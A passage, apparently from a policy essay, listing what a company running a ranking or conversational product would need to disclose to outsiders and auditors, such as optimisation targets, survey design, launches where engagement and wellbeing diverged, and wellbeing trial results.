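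Publishing exact weights could help video makers to exploit a ranking system, so a company might reasonably show some figures only to independent auditors. The most revealing would probably be a record of launches where the measures disagreed. If a company had faced twenty such decisions and picked the design with the most minutes every time, its definition would be clear enough. At a minimum, outsiders would need:

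- what the default and every other mode optimise, with the price that each measure carries in terms of the others
- the exact survey questions, when users see them and what share of users answer
- every launch in which engagement, satisfaction and wellbeing favoured different designs, and which design the company chose
- the size, comparison group and margin of error of each wellbeing trial, with separate results for heavy users and, where they took part, minors
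- the share of users who have changed the default, and what happened to their use and their later judgements of it
- results from the same test conversations after each major update, including conversations with people in crisis
- enough access for independent researchers to check these figures against the company's own records
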